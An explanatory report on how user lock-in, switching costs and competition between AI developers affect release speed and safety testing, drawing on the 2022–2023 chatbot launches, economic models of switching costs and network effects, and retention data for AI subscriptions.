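# User lock-in and competition between AI developers: effects on release speed and attention to risk

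## What lock-in and racing mean for AI products

Since late 2022, a handful of companies have competed to supply the public with general-purpose AI systems, mainly chatbots and assistants that answer questions, write text and code, and carry out tasks. The best known include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People may find it hard to switch once they have settled into a product, which gives each company a reason to reach them before its rivals do. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks a competitor releasing first. Many authors argue that these pressures together bring AI into daily life faster than anyone can identify its risks.

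### Basic terms

A *developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models. A *deployer* is an organisation that builds a developer's model into its own work or products, as a bank does when it runs its customer-service chat on Claude. Microsoft acted as a deployer when it put an OpenAI model into its Bing search engine in 2023.

A *switching cost* is what a customer loses in money, time, data or habit by moving to a rival product. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, points to the conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files that build up with one provider and make leaving harder. *Lock-in* occurs when such costs keep a customer with a product they would otherwise leave. For example, someone is locked in if they would rather use Claude but stay with ChatGPT because it holds three years of notes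 on their job search. A high rate of *retention*, the share of customers still with a service after a given time, cannot establish lock-in by itself because it also includes customers who stay because they like the product.

Many people avoid lock-in by *multihoming*, which means using two or more competing services at once, such as one assistant for recipes and another for spreadsheets. In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% deliberately used different assistants for different tasks.

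A *default* is the option a user gets without choosing, such as an assistant already installed on a phone. Defaults and lock-in often occur together, but they differ because a person can stay with a default for years even when it is easy to leave. In Zou's survey, people who mainly used Gemini were the least likely to divide their tasks between assistants, yet they also reported the lowest switching costs.

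*Racing* means developing or releasing a product faster than a company would if its rivals were held to the same pace. For example, a company is racing if it drops a month of planned testing from a voice assistant because a competitor has announced one for the spring, but not if it ships quickly because its product is ready. Nobody can observe how fast a company would have moved if its rivals had been held to the same pace, so claims about racing usually rest on internal documents, employees' accounts, or release dates that move when a rival's do.

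### The race for users and the race for capability

AI developers compete for users and to build the most capable model, and talk of "the AI race" tends to conflate the two. Competing for users means getting a product into people's hands, and that product need not contain the best model. ChatGPT ran on a model from a series that had finished training in early 2022, according to its launch post (OpenAI, 2022). Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech, told the Washington Post that the underlying technology was not necessarily better than what Google and Meta had built, and that OpenAI's advantage came from letting the public use its models and collecting their ratings for two years. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the story as *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023).

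Companies were competing to build more capable AI years before the release of consumer products such as ChatGPT. In 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its co-founder Bill Gates that competitors' progress in AI had him "very, very worried". Confino (2024) traces Microsoft's investment in AI to that exchange.

Races for users and races for capability threaten safety at different points. A race for users creates pressure at the end of development, when a company may release a finished model with less testing, or with features it chose because they bring people back. Any fault then reaches many people at once. A race for capability threatens safety earlier, because researchers have less time to understand one model before their company trains a stronger one, and money that might have paid for safety research goes to training.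 Some of the resulting harm can occur before any public release, since a developer can misuse a dangerous model internally or thieves can steal it.

A company can also compete to build large models without competing for users, as Anthropic did in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It gave up users for most of a year but kept building large models, which it considered necessary for studying their safety. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. It also warned that rapid progress might set off competitive races in which companies or nations deploy systems they cannot trust.

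Users help a developer build better models by supplying feedback and revenue. Noam Shazeer, the founder of the chatbot company Character.AI, told the Post that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he applied user feedback. Engagement measures how much people use a product, however, and can rise without the product becoming safer. Better models also bring in users, or at least they used to. Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati reported in *How OpenAI’s Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT* that every big upgrade to the model behind ChatGPT had once brought a surge in use, but that some OpenAI staff had since noticed a worrying change in how people reacted to improvements. If ordinary users stop noticing when a model gets better, a developer could lead in capability and gain few customers from it.

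### The argument as a chain of claims

The argument linking lock-in to racing is that firms release early because early users are valuable, and rivals respond by hurrying their own releases, which reduces testing. Products then spread before anyone has measured their effects, and lock-in slows correction once those effects are known. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because one could be true while another is false.

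Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, argued bluntly for early release in an internal email in March 2023. When the industry shifts to a new kind of technology, he wrote, the first company with a product "is the long-term winner just because they got started first". He added that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks. Picciano's *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* reproduces the New York Times article that disclosed the email. An economic model of switching costs suggests why he might be right. His claim would be supported if early users stayed after rivals had caught up in quality, and did so because leaving would take too much money or effort. Late entrants winning users quickly would be evidence against it. But firms act on what their executives believe, so a mistaken belief in the value of being first can hurry a release as much as a correct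 one.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe how a cut in testing might spread from one firm to the next. A company that tests less in order to deploy sooner improves its expected market position and worsens everyone else's, so its competitors cut their own testing to keep up. They all end up investing less in safety than they would prefer, with roughly the same relative positions as before. Formal models of races reach this result only under some conditions. Evidence that it happens in practice would include cases where a firm moved up a release date because of a rival and also shortened its tests or overruled its reviewers. An earlier date alone is weak evidence, since a firm can hire more testers and finish the same work sooner.

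Competition does not lead to thin testing in every industry. Grey and Segerie point to the drug industry, where companies compete hard and delay is expensive, yet they rarely race to the bottom on safety. Regulators demand extensive testing before a drug goes on sale, and a company that cuts corners faces enormous liability. Grey and Segerie argued in 2025 that AI lacked such safeguards. If they are right about the cause, the link between competition and thin testing depends on the rules companies face, and new rules could weaken it without reducing competition.

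To check whether a product's use has outrun measurement of its effects, one can compare the date it reached a large public with the date researchers first had sound measurements of its effects on, for example, learning or mental health. Developers reply that laboratory tests miss much of what goes wrong in ordinary life, so release is itself a way of measuring. OpenAI calls this *iterative deployment*, which means releasing successive systems and applying the lessons from each to the next. In its launch post for ChatGPT, it asked users to report harmful answers that could come up in ordinary use. This argument works well for a limited release but is weaker for a product with a hundred million users, because a much smaller group could have revealed most of the same faults, though very rare harms do need large numbers of users before they appear.

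The claim about slow correction is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma. People can still change a technology's course early on, when they do not know its effects, but by the time they do, the technology is so embedded that changing it is costly and disruptive. For AI products, evidence for the claim would include customers who know of a harm and want to leave but stay because of what they would lose, or a regulator that drops a remedy because too many organisations depend on the product. Quick departures after a scandal would count against it. AI services are easier to correct than most embedded technologies in one respect, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user overnight. Lock-in does not prevent such a repair, but it weakens one of the developer's reasons to make it, since most dissatisfied customers will not leave soon.

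### From ChatGPT to the Bing and Bard launches

The large technology companies had chatbots before ChatGPT but had grown wary of releasing them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016, after users goaded it into racist posts. Google began giving consumers limited access to its LaMDA model in August 2022. Meta released a chatbot called Blenderbot the same month, but it drew little interest. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later called it boring and blamed the care taken to make it safe. In November Meta pulled Galactica, a tool for summarising scientific research, after three days of criticism. The Philadelphia Inquirer's story recounts these episodes as background to the pressure that followed.

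OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside its next large model, GPT-4. In mid-November 2022 the company heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. "We got to ship this in two weeks," one person recalled in a Reuters report of June 2026, carried by Inside Retail. ChatGPT came out on 30 November. This is close to a textbook case of racing, because a rival's project led OpenAI to release earlier than it had planned, although the account comes from unnamed people more than three years later. In public, OpenAI said it wanted feedback on what it called a research preview. The two explanations are compatible, because OpenAI could have released ChatGPT to get feedback and done so that month because of Anthropic.

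There is little sign, however, that OpenAI was trying to secure a mass of early users. According to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023), the launch was so quiet that many employees, including some in safety functions, did not realise it had happened. Staff who knew of it bet on how many people would use the product in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but the product passed a million users in five days. Altman was telling people in December that "it's a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now", according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2022).

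At Google, employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. According to the same report, Jeff Dean, who led its AI work, answered that Google had far more "reputational risk" than a start-up and was moving "more conservatively". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said it had to be "bold and responsible". Besides safety, Google had commercial reasons for restraint. A New York Times report from that December, excerpted by beSpacific, noted that a chatbot is poorly suited to carrying the ads that pay for search. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, told the Post that Google had lacked a strong enough business incentive to risk its reputation, and that ChatGPT changed this. Google's management declared a "code red" and by January had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harm. At Meta, employees circulated memos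 urging faster approvals.

Pichai announced a chatbot named Bard on 6 February 2023, under pressure from ChatGPT's popularity, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft presented its new Bing the next day, and Nadella said at the event, "A race starts today" (GeekWire). He told another interviewer that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. The companies were competing for search users and advertising revenue. Google held about 93% of the search market and Bing slightly over 3%, according to figures in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023). Microsoft's finance chief discussed the company's advertising business with investors on launch day, according to the transcript of *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (Microsoft, 2023). Haste hurt Google that same week, when Bard made a factual error in a promotional video and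 Google's parent company lost more than $100 billion in market value.

Employees at both companies had raised objections. In March 2023, two Google employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the release of a chatbot that they believed made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google opened Bard to the public later that month, about six weeks after Microsoft's launch. Ten months earlier, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had warned in writing that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and degrade critical thinking. The Times article that Picciano reproduces drew on 15 current and former employees and internal documents. The companies replied that they had limited the initial releases and built filters against hate speech and obviously harmful content. In an email from the same weeks, Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error"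 to worry at that moment "about things that can be fixed later". He wrote it after Microsoft had launched, so the email is evidence of how some executives were thinking but cannot explain the launch date.

OpenAI also released GPT-4 in March. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model, defines "acceleration risk" as the danger that racing lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and speeds up AI development as a whole. OpenAI gave this risk as one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement before launch, which is evidence that a leading developer can hold a model back during a race. Expert forecasters consulted by OpenAI predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the risk, but the company released the model without the extra delay.

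Later in March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking developers to pause work on the most advanced systems. The letter, quoted in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, described the developers as "locked in an out-of-control race" and brought the complaint about speed to a general audience. Microsoft gained less from its head start than Schillace's reasoning implied. Before the end of the year, Nadella described his challenge to Google as "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

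## Why an early customer is worth more when leaving is costly

Economists have studied since the 1980s why a company might gain from reaching customers before its rivals do. If customers find it hard to leave, a company that wins them now can charge them more later. In most of the theory, the company therefore attracts them with a low introductory price. An AI developer might instead cut weeks of testing to release its product sooner.

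### A model with two purchases

The survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006, published as a handbook chapter in 2007) sets out the simplest version of the argument. Two companies sell the same product to one customer, who buys once in each of two periods. Each unit costs *c* to supply. If the customer changes companies in the second period, they bear a switching cost *s*. Neither company can promise in the first period what it will charge in the second.

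In the second period, the rival will sell for as little as *c*, but a customer who switches also bears *s*, so the current supplier can charge just under *c* + *s* and keep the sale. It earns a profit of *s*. Both companies foresee this in the first period. If a dollar next period is worth *d* dollars today, winning the customer is worth *ds*, so the companies undercut each other until the loss on the first sale equals that gain. The first-period price therefore falls to *c* − *ds*. Farrell and Klemperer leave out discounting, so their first-period price is *c* − *s*.

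Suppose an AI assistant costs $20 per period to supply, switching costs the customer $15, and *d* is 0.9. The later price is $35 and the first price is $6.50. The company loses $13.50 on the first sale and earns $15 on the second, which is worth $13.50 today. The customer pays $38 in today's money, the same as if switching were free and the price stayed at $20, so in this version lock-in delays payment but leaves neither side better off.

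That result depends on several assumptions. The two products are identical. The customer is certain to want one unit in each period and would pay more than *c* + *s* rather than go without. The companies can charge new and existing customers different prices. Most importantly, at least two equally placed companies compete for the first sale. A company that reaches the market alone has no rival to undercut, so it can keep the later profit of $15 instead of giving it away in advance, which is the clearest reason in the model for wanting to be first.

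An established company's extra profit from a customer totals $15 in today's money over the customer's expected lifetime, rather than $15 every year. Farrell and Klemperer show that it equals the switching cost in a market that new companies can enter in every period, and in which each customer has some chance of still needing the product next time. With the same numbers and an 80% chance, newcomers charge $9.20 and established companies charge $24.20. The established price is well below $35 because a customer who leaves can now take another company's introductory offer. Biglaiser, Crémer and Dobos similarly find that when a monopolist faces a new entrant in every period and all customers have the same switching cost, its profits over all periods equal those from a single period.

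Companies may also spend the expected profit on something other than discounts. Very low prices can attract people who never buy again, and Farrell and Klemperer note that companies may spend the money on advertising instead. Many chatbots already have a free version, which leaves little room to cut the price further. If the assistant in the example cost only $10 to supply, the formula would give a first price of minus $3.50, and the company would have to pay people to use the assistant. It could release the product earlier instead. Farrell and Klemperer model prices, not release dates, so the point about earlier release is an inference from their work. They also point out that a company can exploit locked-in customers through low quality as easily as through high prices. An AI developer could do this by neglecting reliability or safety once its customers are locked in.

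Early discounts are less effective when customers look ahead. In the model in *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987), these customers respond less to a low first price because they realise that a company with a large market share will charge more later, which makes it less attractive to be tied to.

Klemperer (1995) explains in *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* that a company charging old and new customers the same price must choose between a low price that gains market share and a high one that profits from the customers it already has. The more it values future profit, the more profit it will give up now to gain market share. Farrell and Klemperer therefore expect lower prices in fast-growing markets and higher ones from companies that need cash quickly. There is some evidence for the second prediction. Chevalier and Scharfstein (1996), whose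 work they cite, found that supermarket chains short of money raised their prices in recessions relative to other chains. By the same reasoning, an AI developer with patient investors can afford to lose money on its users for longer than one that is running out of funds.

Estimates of switching costs vary widely. Farrell and Klemperer report that Kim and colleagues (2003) put the cost of moving a Norwegian bank loan at about 4% of the loan. Shum (1999) estimated the average cost of changing breakfast cereal at $3.43, more than the price of any brand. The cereal figure may partly reflect taste, since changing brands does not involve transferring records. Both studies assume that buyers think only about the current purchase, so they do not test the parts of the theory that involve planning ahead.

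### When the number of other users matters

A switching cost comes from a customer's own history with a company. A *network effect* occurs when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes direct network effects from indirect ones. Telephones have a direct effect, since each one becomes more useful when more households have one. Personal computers have an indirect effect, since programmers write more software for a kind of computer that many people own, which makes it more useful.

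AI assistants are more like computers than telephones, because their users benefit one another mostly indirectly. A chatbot's answer to a tax question doesn't improve just because the user's neighbour has an account, but other companies have more reason to build add-ons for an assistant with many users, and feedback from those users can help improve the model.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, a customer will pay *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is the value of the product by itself and *v*(*y*) is the value added by a network of expected size *y*. Customers choose before they know how large each network will be, so the same market can have several outcomes, depending on what they expect. Two companies may both survive if customers expect them to share the market, but if customers expect one to dominate, they will pay more for its product and it may do so. When two products are incompatible, a company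 that everyone expects to have no users sells nothing if its rival's network adds at least as much value for each user as the keenest customer would pay, above production cost, for the product alone. If that customer would pay $10 above cost, the rival's network must be worth at least $10 to each user.

An early release could help a company by shaping these expectations, even if few of its first users are locked in. An announcement could do the same. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) lists announcing products in advance among the common ways to compete for early adopters. Announcing a product early, as Google did with Bard, may persuade some customers to wait while testing continues, but it also publicly commits the company to a date.

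Chance can also decide which product leads. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines people arriving in random order to choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. At first, everyone takes their favourite. Suppose that people who prefer B initially rate it 50 points higher than A, and that each adopter adds one point to a technology's rating. If a run of early arrivals puts A more than 50 adopters ahead, even people who naturally prefer B choose A, and nobody picks B again. A can win this way even if B would have been better with the same number of users.

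Arthur calls this lock-in too, but he means a condition of the whole market. New customers keep choosing the leader although they have no files or habits to lose by choosing its rival. A product can therefore stay ahead without any switching costs. But Arthur's model leaves out much of what AI companies do. In the model, nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices, and adopters cannot delay their choice or guess what later adopters will choose. A real company that saw its rival pulling ahead could cut its price before the gap became too wide.

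Klemperer accepts that a company with a better future product can sometimes overcome an early leader by charging little at first. But he thinks late developers more often struggle, which gives early adopters' preferences too much weight. His example is the QWERTY keyboard, since early typists had little reason to wait for another layout, whether or not it was better. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the history of the keyboard and, more broadly, the importance of network effects, though Klemperer considers their broader view a minority one. If early adopters of AI care more about new abilities than about reliability, the same process could favour products that suit them over products that would suit the wider public.

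### What a month's delay costs

Applying these ideas to release dates requires knowing how much a customer who may leave is worth. Suppose a customer brings in a profit of *m* a year and has a probability *q* of staying for each further year. The expected total profit is *m* + *mq* + *mq*² + …, which equals *m*/(1 − *q*). The table uses a profit of $120 a year, or $10 a month. Measured retention for AI products ranges from about 20% to 45%, so the last row describes customers who are much more likely to stay.

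| Annual chance of staying | Expected profit per customer | With future profit discounted at *d* = 0.9 | Expected profit from 100,000 customers, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $150 | $146 | $15.0 million |
| 45% | $218 | $202 | $21.8 million |
| 80% | $600 | $429 | $60.0 million |

A customer's value rises slowly with retention at first, then steeply. Raising retention from 20% to 45% adds $68 per customer, while raising it from 45% to 80% adds $382. The $120 must be profit after the cost of running the model, so a $10 monthly subscription would yield less than that. The formula also includes customers who stay because they like the product, and a developer that releases late may win many of them anyway.

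In this example with invented figures, a developer is deciding whether to spend one more month on testing. During that month, 100,000 people would sign up with a rival and stay with it permanently. People who simply join the developer a month later cost it nothing, because the example ignores discounting. The extra testing would lower by one percentage point the chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage, which avoids $100 million of expected harm. The developer expects to bear 20% of any damage through lawsuits, fines and lost sales.

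Waiting therefore saves the developer $20 million in expected harm. At 20% retention, waiting loses it customers worth $15 million, so waiting is better. At 45%, the lost customers are worth $21.8 million, so releasing is better. At 80%, they are worth $60 million, and the developer would wait only if it bore more than 60% of the harm. In general, a month's delay costs a firm more than it saves when the number of customers lost, multiplied by *m*/(1 − *q*), exceeds the firm's share of the harm avoided.

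The other $80 million of expected harm is a *hazard externality*, the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others. The lost customers matter much less to society than to the developer, because the rival gains most of what the developer loses. Waiting would be worthwhile for society in all three cases unless the public lost more than $100 million by going without the product for a month. This assumes that the rival's product does not expose people to the same danger. If it did, one developer's delay would protect far fewer of them.

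In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a similar argument about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. They expect the cost of automating work to fall faster than the cost of having people check it. A firm may then profit from using agents whose work nobody has verified, while others bear much of the risk.

Lock-in may also reduce the share of harm that a developer bears. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a company that sells an AI system to a deployer. The deployer can monitor the system for faults, but evidence of a fault is less useful to a customer that cannot credibly threaten to leave. A locked-in deployer therefore monitors less, regulators get less of the evidence they need to impose a penalty, and the seller spends less on reducing the chance or size of harm. In their worked example, the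 chance of harm is 60% without any such spending, and it falls to 27% when switching costs are low but only to 37% when they are high. Burnat and Davidson chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so these percentages are not estimates for any real product. If the mechanism is right, lock-in encourages early release both by making customers more valuable and by making harm less expensive to the company that causes it.

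### Why being first may bring little

However, some of the same theory suggests that a company with many locked-in customers may compete less for new ones. If it has to charge everyone the same price, any discount for new customers also goes to existing customers who would have stayed without it. In the model in *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1988), the company with locked-in customers typically concentrates on serving them and leaves new buyers to its rival, even when there are network effects or economies of scale. Switching costs then make it easier for a new company to enter the market, provided that enough people have yet to choose a supplier.

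An early lead can shrink quickly. *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs* (Beggs and Klemperer, 1992) models two companies in a market where new customers arrive in every period and some old ones leave. The larger company charges more and so wins fewer of the new customers. According to Farrell and Klemperer's summary of the model, the gap between a company's market share and its long-run level shrinks by more than half each period. If the two companies are otherwise equal, one that starts with 80% of the market will have less than 65% after one period and less than 58% after two. Both companies still earn more than they would without switching costs, so the leader can lose market share and remain profitable.

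*Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs* (2015) similarly finds that switching costs raise prices when market shares are sufficiently unequal. Rhodes (2013), in *Re-examining the Effects of Switching Costs*, concludes that switching costs are more likely to raise prices in the short run. A dominant company's high prices leave room for a cheaper rival. But Farrell and Klemperer warn that a leader whose size gives it lower costs can instead charge less than its rivals and drive them out. That could happen in AI, where a company with more customers can spread the cost of training a model more widely.

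A leader whose existing customers are unlikely to leave may also be slow to release new products. Farrell and Klemperer cite a result by Good (2006) in which switching costs lead an established company to delay innovation, let newcomers introduce new products and then imitate them. Google held back LaMDA before ChatGPT came out, which fits this pattern, although Google said its reason was the risk to its reputation. On this account, the pressure to hurry falls mainly on companies with few customers to protect, such as Microsoft in search.

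Economists call the benefit of entering a market before others a *first-mover advantage*, but even in theory, entering early does not always bring one. Klemperer (1987), in *Entry Deterrence in Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, shows that a company able to enter early may earn less over time than an otherwise identical company that has to wait. Late entrants also appear among the standard examples of companies that came to dominate a market. *W. Brian Arthur*, a summary of Arthur's work on his website, mentions Facebook's victory over Myspace and Google's over Yahoo and AltaVista, and both winners started after the companies they overtook. A few cases cannot establish how often early entrants lose, but they are evidence against the idea that the first product wins simply because it came first.

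Farrell and Klemperer argue that entering a market is easier on a small scale than on a large one. A newcomer can fairly easily attract people who have not yet chosen a supplier, but winning over a rival's customers is harder, and those who do switch tend to be the least loyal. A head start of a few weeks should therefore matter less when most potential users have yet to try any AI assistant than when most have already settled on one.

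If lock-in is weak, the gain from early release is small in any market. In the model with free entry, a switching cost of $15 adds only $15 of profit per customer, so if a company earned $150 per customer, most of that would come from something else, such as a better product or lower costs. Customers who leave easily will also leave a rival, so at 20% retention, four in five of the people who joined a rival during the month of testing would be looking for another assistant within a year. If the developer in the illustration eventually won back half of the customers it had lost, its cost of waiting would fall by half. At 45% retention, that would reduce the cost from $21.8 million to $10.9 million, and the developer would do better to finish the tests.

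## What ties people and organisations to an AI product, and how tightly

A head start is worth more to a developer if its early users would lose something by leaving. They can take some things, such as a file of old conversations, to a rival quite easily. They would have to leave other things behind, either because the developer keeps them or because they work properly with only one model.

### What a person leaves behind

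AI assistants store past conversations, and many also build a *memory*, a profile of the user that they draw on later. Someone who has used one for a year no longer has to explain that they are vegetarian or that their daughter is preparing for a chemistry exam. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop on portable memory, distinguishes facts the user has stated from conclusions the model has drawn. A user can copy the stated facts to another assistant by hand or with an import tool. The conclusions are harder to move, because the user may not know what they are and each company designs its memory for its own product.

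A summary may be a poor substitute for the full record. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, tested a model on questions about 100 legal contracts. When they replaced the passage containing the answer with a summary of the same length, the quality score fell by 0.21, almost as much as when they replaced it with irrelevant text. Condensing the irrelevant parts of a contract changed the score by at most 0.013. If personal histories work the same way, users could leave most of their history behind and lose little, provided they knew which parts they would need later.

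Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, point out that people forget much of what they say within weeks, while the company's system keeps it. A user therefore depends on the company for a record of their own past. Dorri and Zwick expect leaving to be psychologically as well as practically difficult, but they offer this as a proposition for others to test. *The Memory Wars* (2025) likens switching to "a cognitive amputation", which seems too strong for most users. The system's memory also goes out of date, and a profile built during a job search is of little use once the person has a job.

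Habit also ties people to a product. Regular users learn how to phrase a request and which answers to double-check, and they can't export that knowledge. They can probably relearn it fairly quickly, since every major chatbot accepts requests typed in ordinary language. In Zou's survey, the lowest score any product's users gave habit as a reason for their choice was 3.3 out of 5, from people who mainly used Claude. The lowest score for switching costs was 2.9, from Gemini's users. These scores are self-reported, and people find it hard to notice their own habits.

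Some users would also miss the assistant itself if they switched. Between 28% and 38% of users in each age group told Zou that they used AI for companionship, although many of them may not be particularly attached to one product. Those who are would lose a familiar manner of talking, which a rival could imitate from old transcripts but might not get right. They could also lose it by staying, as users of GPT-4o did when OpenAI withdrew the model.

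### What an organisation has to rebuild

A business that builds on a model writes standing instructions for it, called prompts, and tests that check its answers. Both are text files that the business owns and can copy in seconds, but a prompt that gets one model to sort insurance claims correctly may not work with another. The business therefore has to rerun its tests and perhaps rewrite its prompts. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, includes prompt libraries and tests tuned to one model's behaviour among switching costs. These tests also catch dangerous or embarrassing faults, so a business that switches in a hurry may deploy a model it has barely checked for them.

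A business that stays with one developer still has to do some of this work. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that none of the ten most popular models on one marketplace had existed ten months earlier. A business must also repeat its tests to adopt its current developer's latest model, so only part of the work of switching comes from changing developer.

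Connections to other software can take longer to replace. An AI agent may need access to a company's email, customer database and code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, lets developers reuse much of the connecting software. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that products using MCP still handle logins and model choice in partly different ways. A company that switches must therefore issue new credentials and decide again what the agent may read or change. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also become part of the automated systems that test and assemble a company's software, and engineers have to adapt those systems when the company changes agents.

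Many organisations buy AI through a cloud provider, which rents them computing power and stores their data. Banks, hospitals and public bodies also need a supplier that will document how it handles data and accept legal liability. Renegotiating those terms takes time, but the contract may tie a customer more to the cloud provider than to the AI developer. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a Microsoft cloud customer can switch from an OpenAI model to Claude without changing cloud provider. A customer is tied more closely to a developer if it has *fine-tuned* a model, meaning trained it further on the customer's own examples. The customer can reuse those examples with another developer's model, but it may have to repeat the training.

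Agents that work on a task for days or weeks accumulate a different kind of record, covering what they have read and tried. A mistake in transferring that record can ruin the task. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues deleted single early observations from 100 agent transcripts, and the agents' success rate fell from 100% to 1% or less. The transcripts were artificial, and a real agent could often look up a missing fact again, so the result shows how serious a loss can be but not how often one would occur.

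Lu and colleagues also measured the cost of moving such a history to a new provider. A model rereads the history every time the agent acts, so providers keep a processed copy, called a *cache*, and charge much less for the text in it. A new provider has no such copy. They sent identical histories to a DeepSeek model, which had cached them, and a Qwen model, which had not. With a history of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for), the first request to Qwen cost about 25 times as much as another request to DeepSeek.

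Switching costs less than that ratio suggests. At Qwen's listed price, the first request cost less than two US cents, and later requests were cheaper because Qwen had its own cached copy. The first request also cost 44% less than sending the same uncached history to DeepSeek, which a customer has to do whenever DeepSeek's copy expires. Reading the history once would cost about a dollar with a model priced at $10 per million tokens, the figure Taboga gives for Claude Fable 5. At that price, a company moving 10,000 agents would pay about $10,000, which is probably far less than it would spend on checking that they still worked.

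*The AI boom is following a familiar script*, a note by the consultancy Fideres, predicts that these costs will compound as businesses build more workflows and agents around one model. Businesses can limit them by planning ahead. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) describes software that gives a company one interface to many models, so it can redirect requests without rebuilding each application. This helps less when a product relies on something only one model offers. According to *Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy paper that includes a survey of organisations, many enterprises already use several providers, probably because lock-in to earlier technologies made them wary.

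### How long paying customers stay

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of paying consumers, uses 114 billion credit and debit card transactions by 174 million American consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. The description on each payment identified the AI company, and anonymous identifiers linked each person's payments over time, so the researchers could see when someone started or stopped paying for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok.

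Annual retention ranged from 20% to 45% across the providers, lower than for many other subscription products, and switching rose around major model releases. Egan and colleagues also estimated a model of consumer choice, in which people differed much more in their taste for AI in general than in their taste for a particular provider. Those who valued an OpenAI product tended to value an Anthropic one too, and consumers were highly sensitive to price. These findings suggest that people who pay for AI products have weak ties to their provider.

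When a service retains 20% of its subscribers, some of the other 80% have stopped using AI rather than moved to a rival, and others may have returned to the free version of the same product. A person who cancels a paid ChatGPT plan but keeps using the free one counts as a lost customer in card data, although OpenAI still has their history. Only 2.9% of consumers in the sample paid for any of the four services in April 2026. The study excludes business customers and people who use only free versions, and either group could behave quite differently.

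Emailed receipts give a higher estimate of retention. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed more than 43,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who had not also been paying for Claude were still subscribers. The method can miss cancellations because it treats some subscriptions as active for up to 400 days unless a cancellation appears. The sample also includes many long-standing customers, who tend to leave more slowly than new ones.

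*Anthropic's breakout month*, published by Ramp, reported that about 4% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business customers cancelled each month. Ramp provides corporate cards and pays invoices, so it can see what its clients spend on AI. The table converts each measurement to an annual rate, assuming that customers keep leaving at the same pace. It then applies the earlier illustration's profit of $120 a year per customer.

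| Source | Customers | Measured rate | Annual retention | Expected profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and colleagues | American consumers with paid plans | 20–45% stay for a year | 20–45% | $150–$218 |
| YipitData | ChatGPT subscribers also paying for Claude | 72.5% stay for six months | 53% | $253 |
| Ramp | Businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic | About 4% leave each month | 61% | $310 |
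| YipitData | Other ChatGPT subscribers | 80.4% stay for six months | 65% | $339 |

In that illustration, early release paid off when each customer lost by waiting was worth more than $200. Only the lower part of Egan and colleagues' range is below $200, so the disagreement between sources could change a developer's decision. For consumers, the card study deserves the most weight because it is far larger and does not rely on guesses about whether someone is still paying, but applying its range to businesses would be a mistake.

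YipitData's receipts also help separate switching from cancelling. Of the 2,439 people who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude in December, about two-thirds still paid for both in June, 24.7% paid only for Claude and 5.0% only for ChatGPT. The rest paid for neither, so about nine in ten of those who dropped ChatGPT were still paying for Claude. People who paid for both had already learned to use a second assistant, so dropping one was easier for them than for most subscribers.

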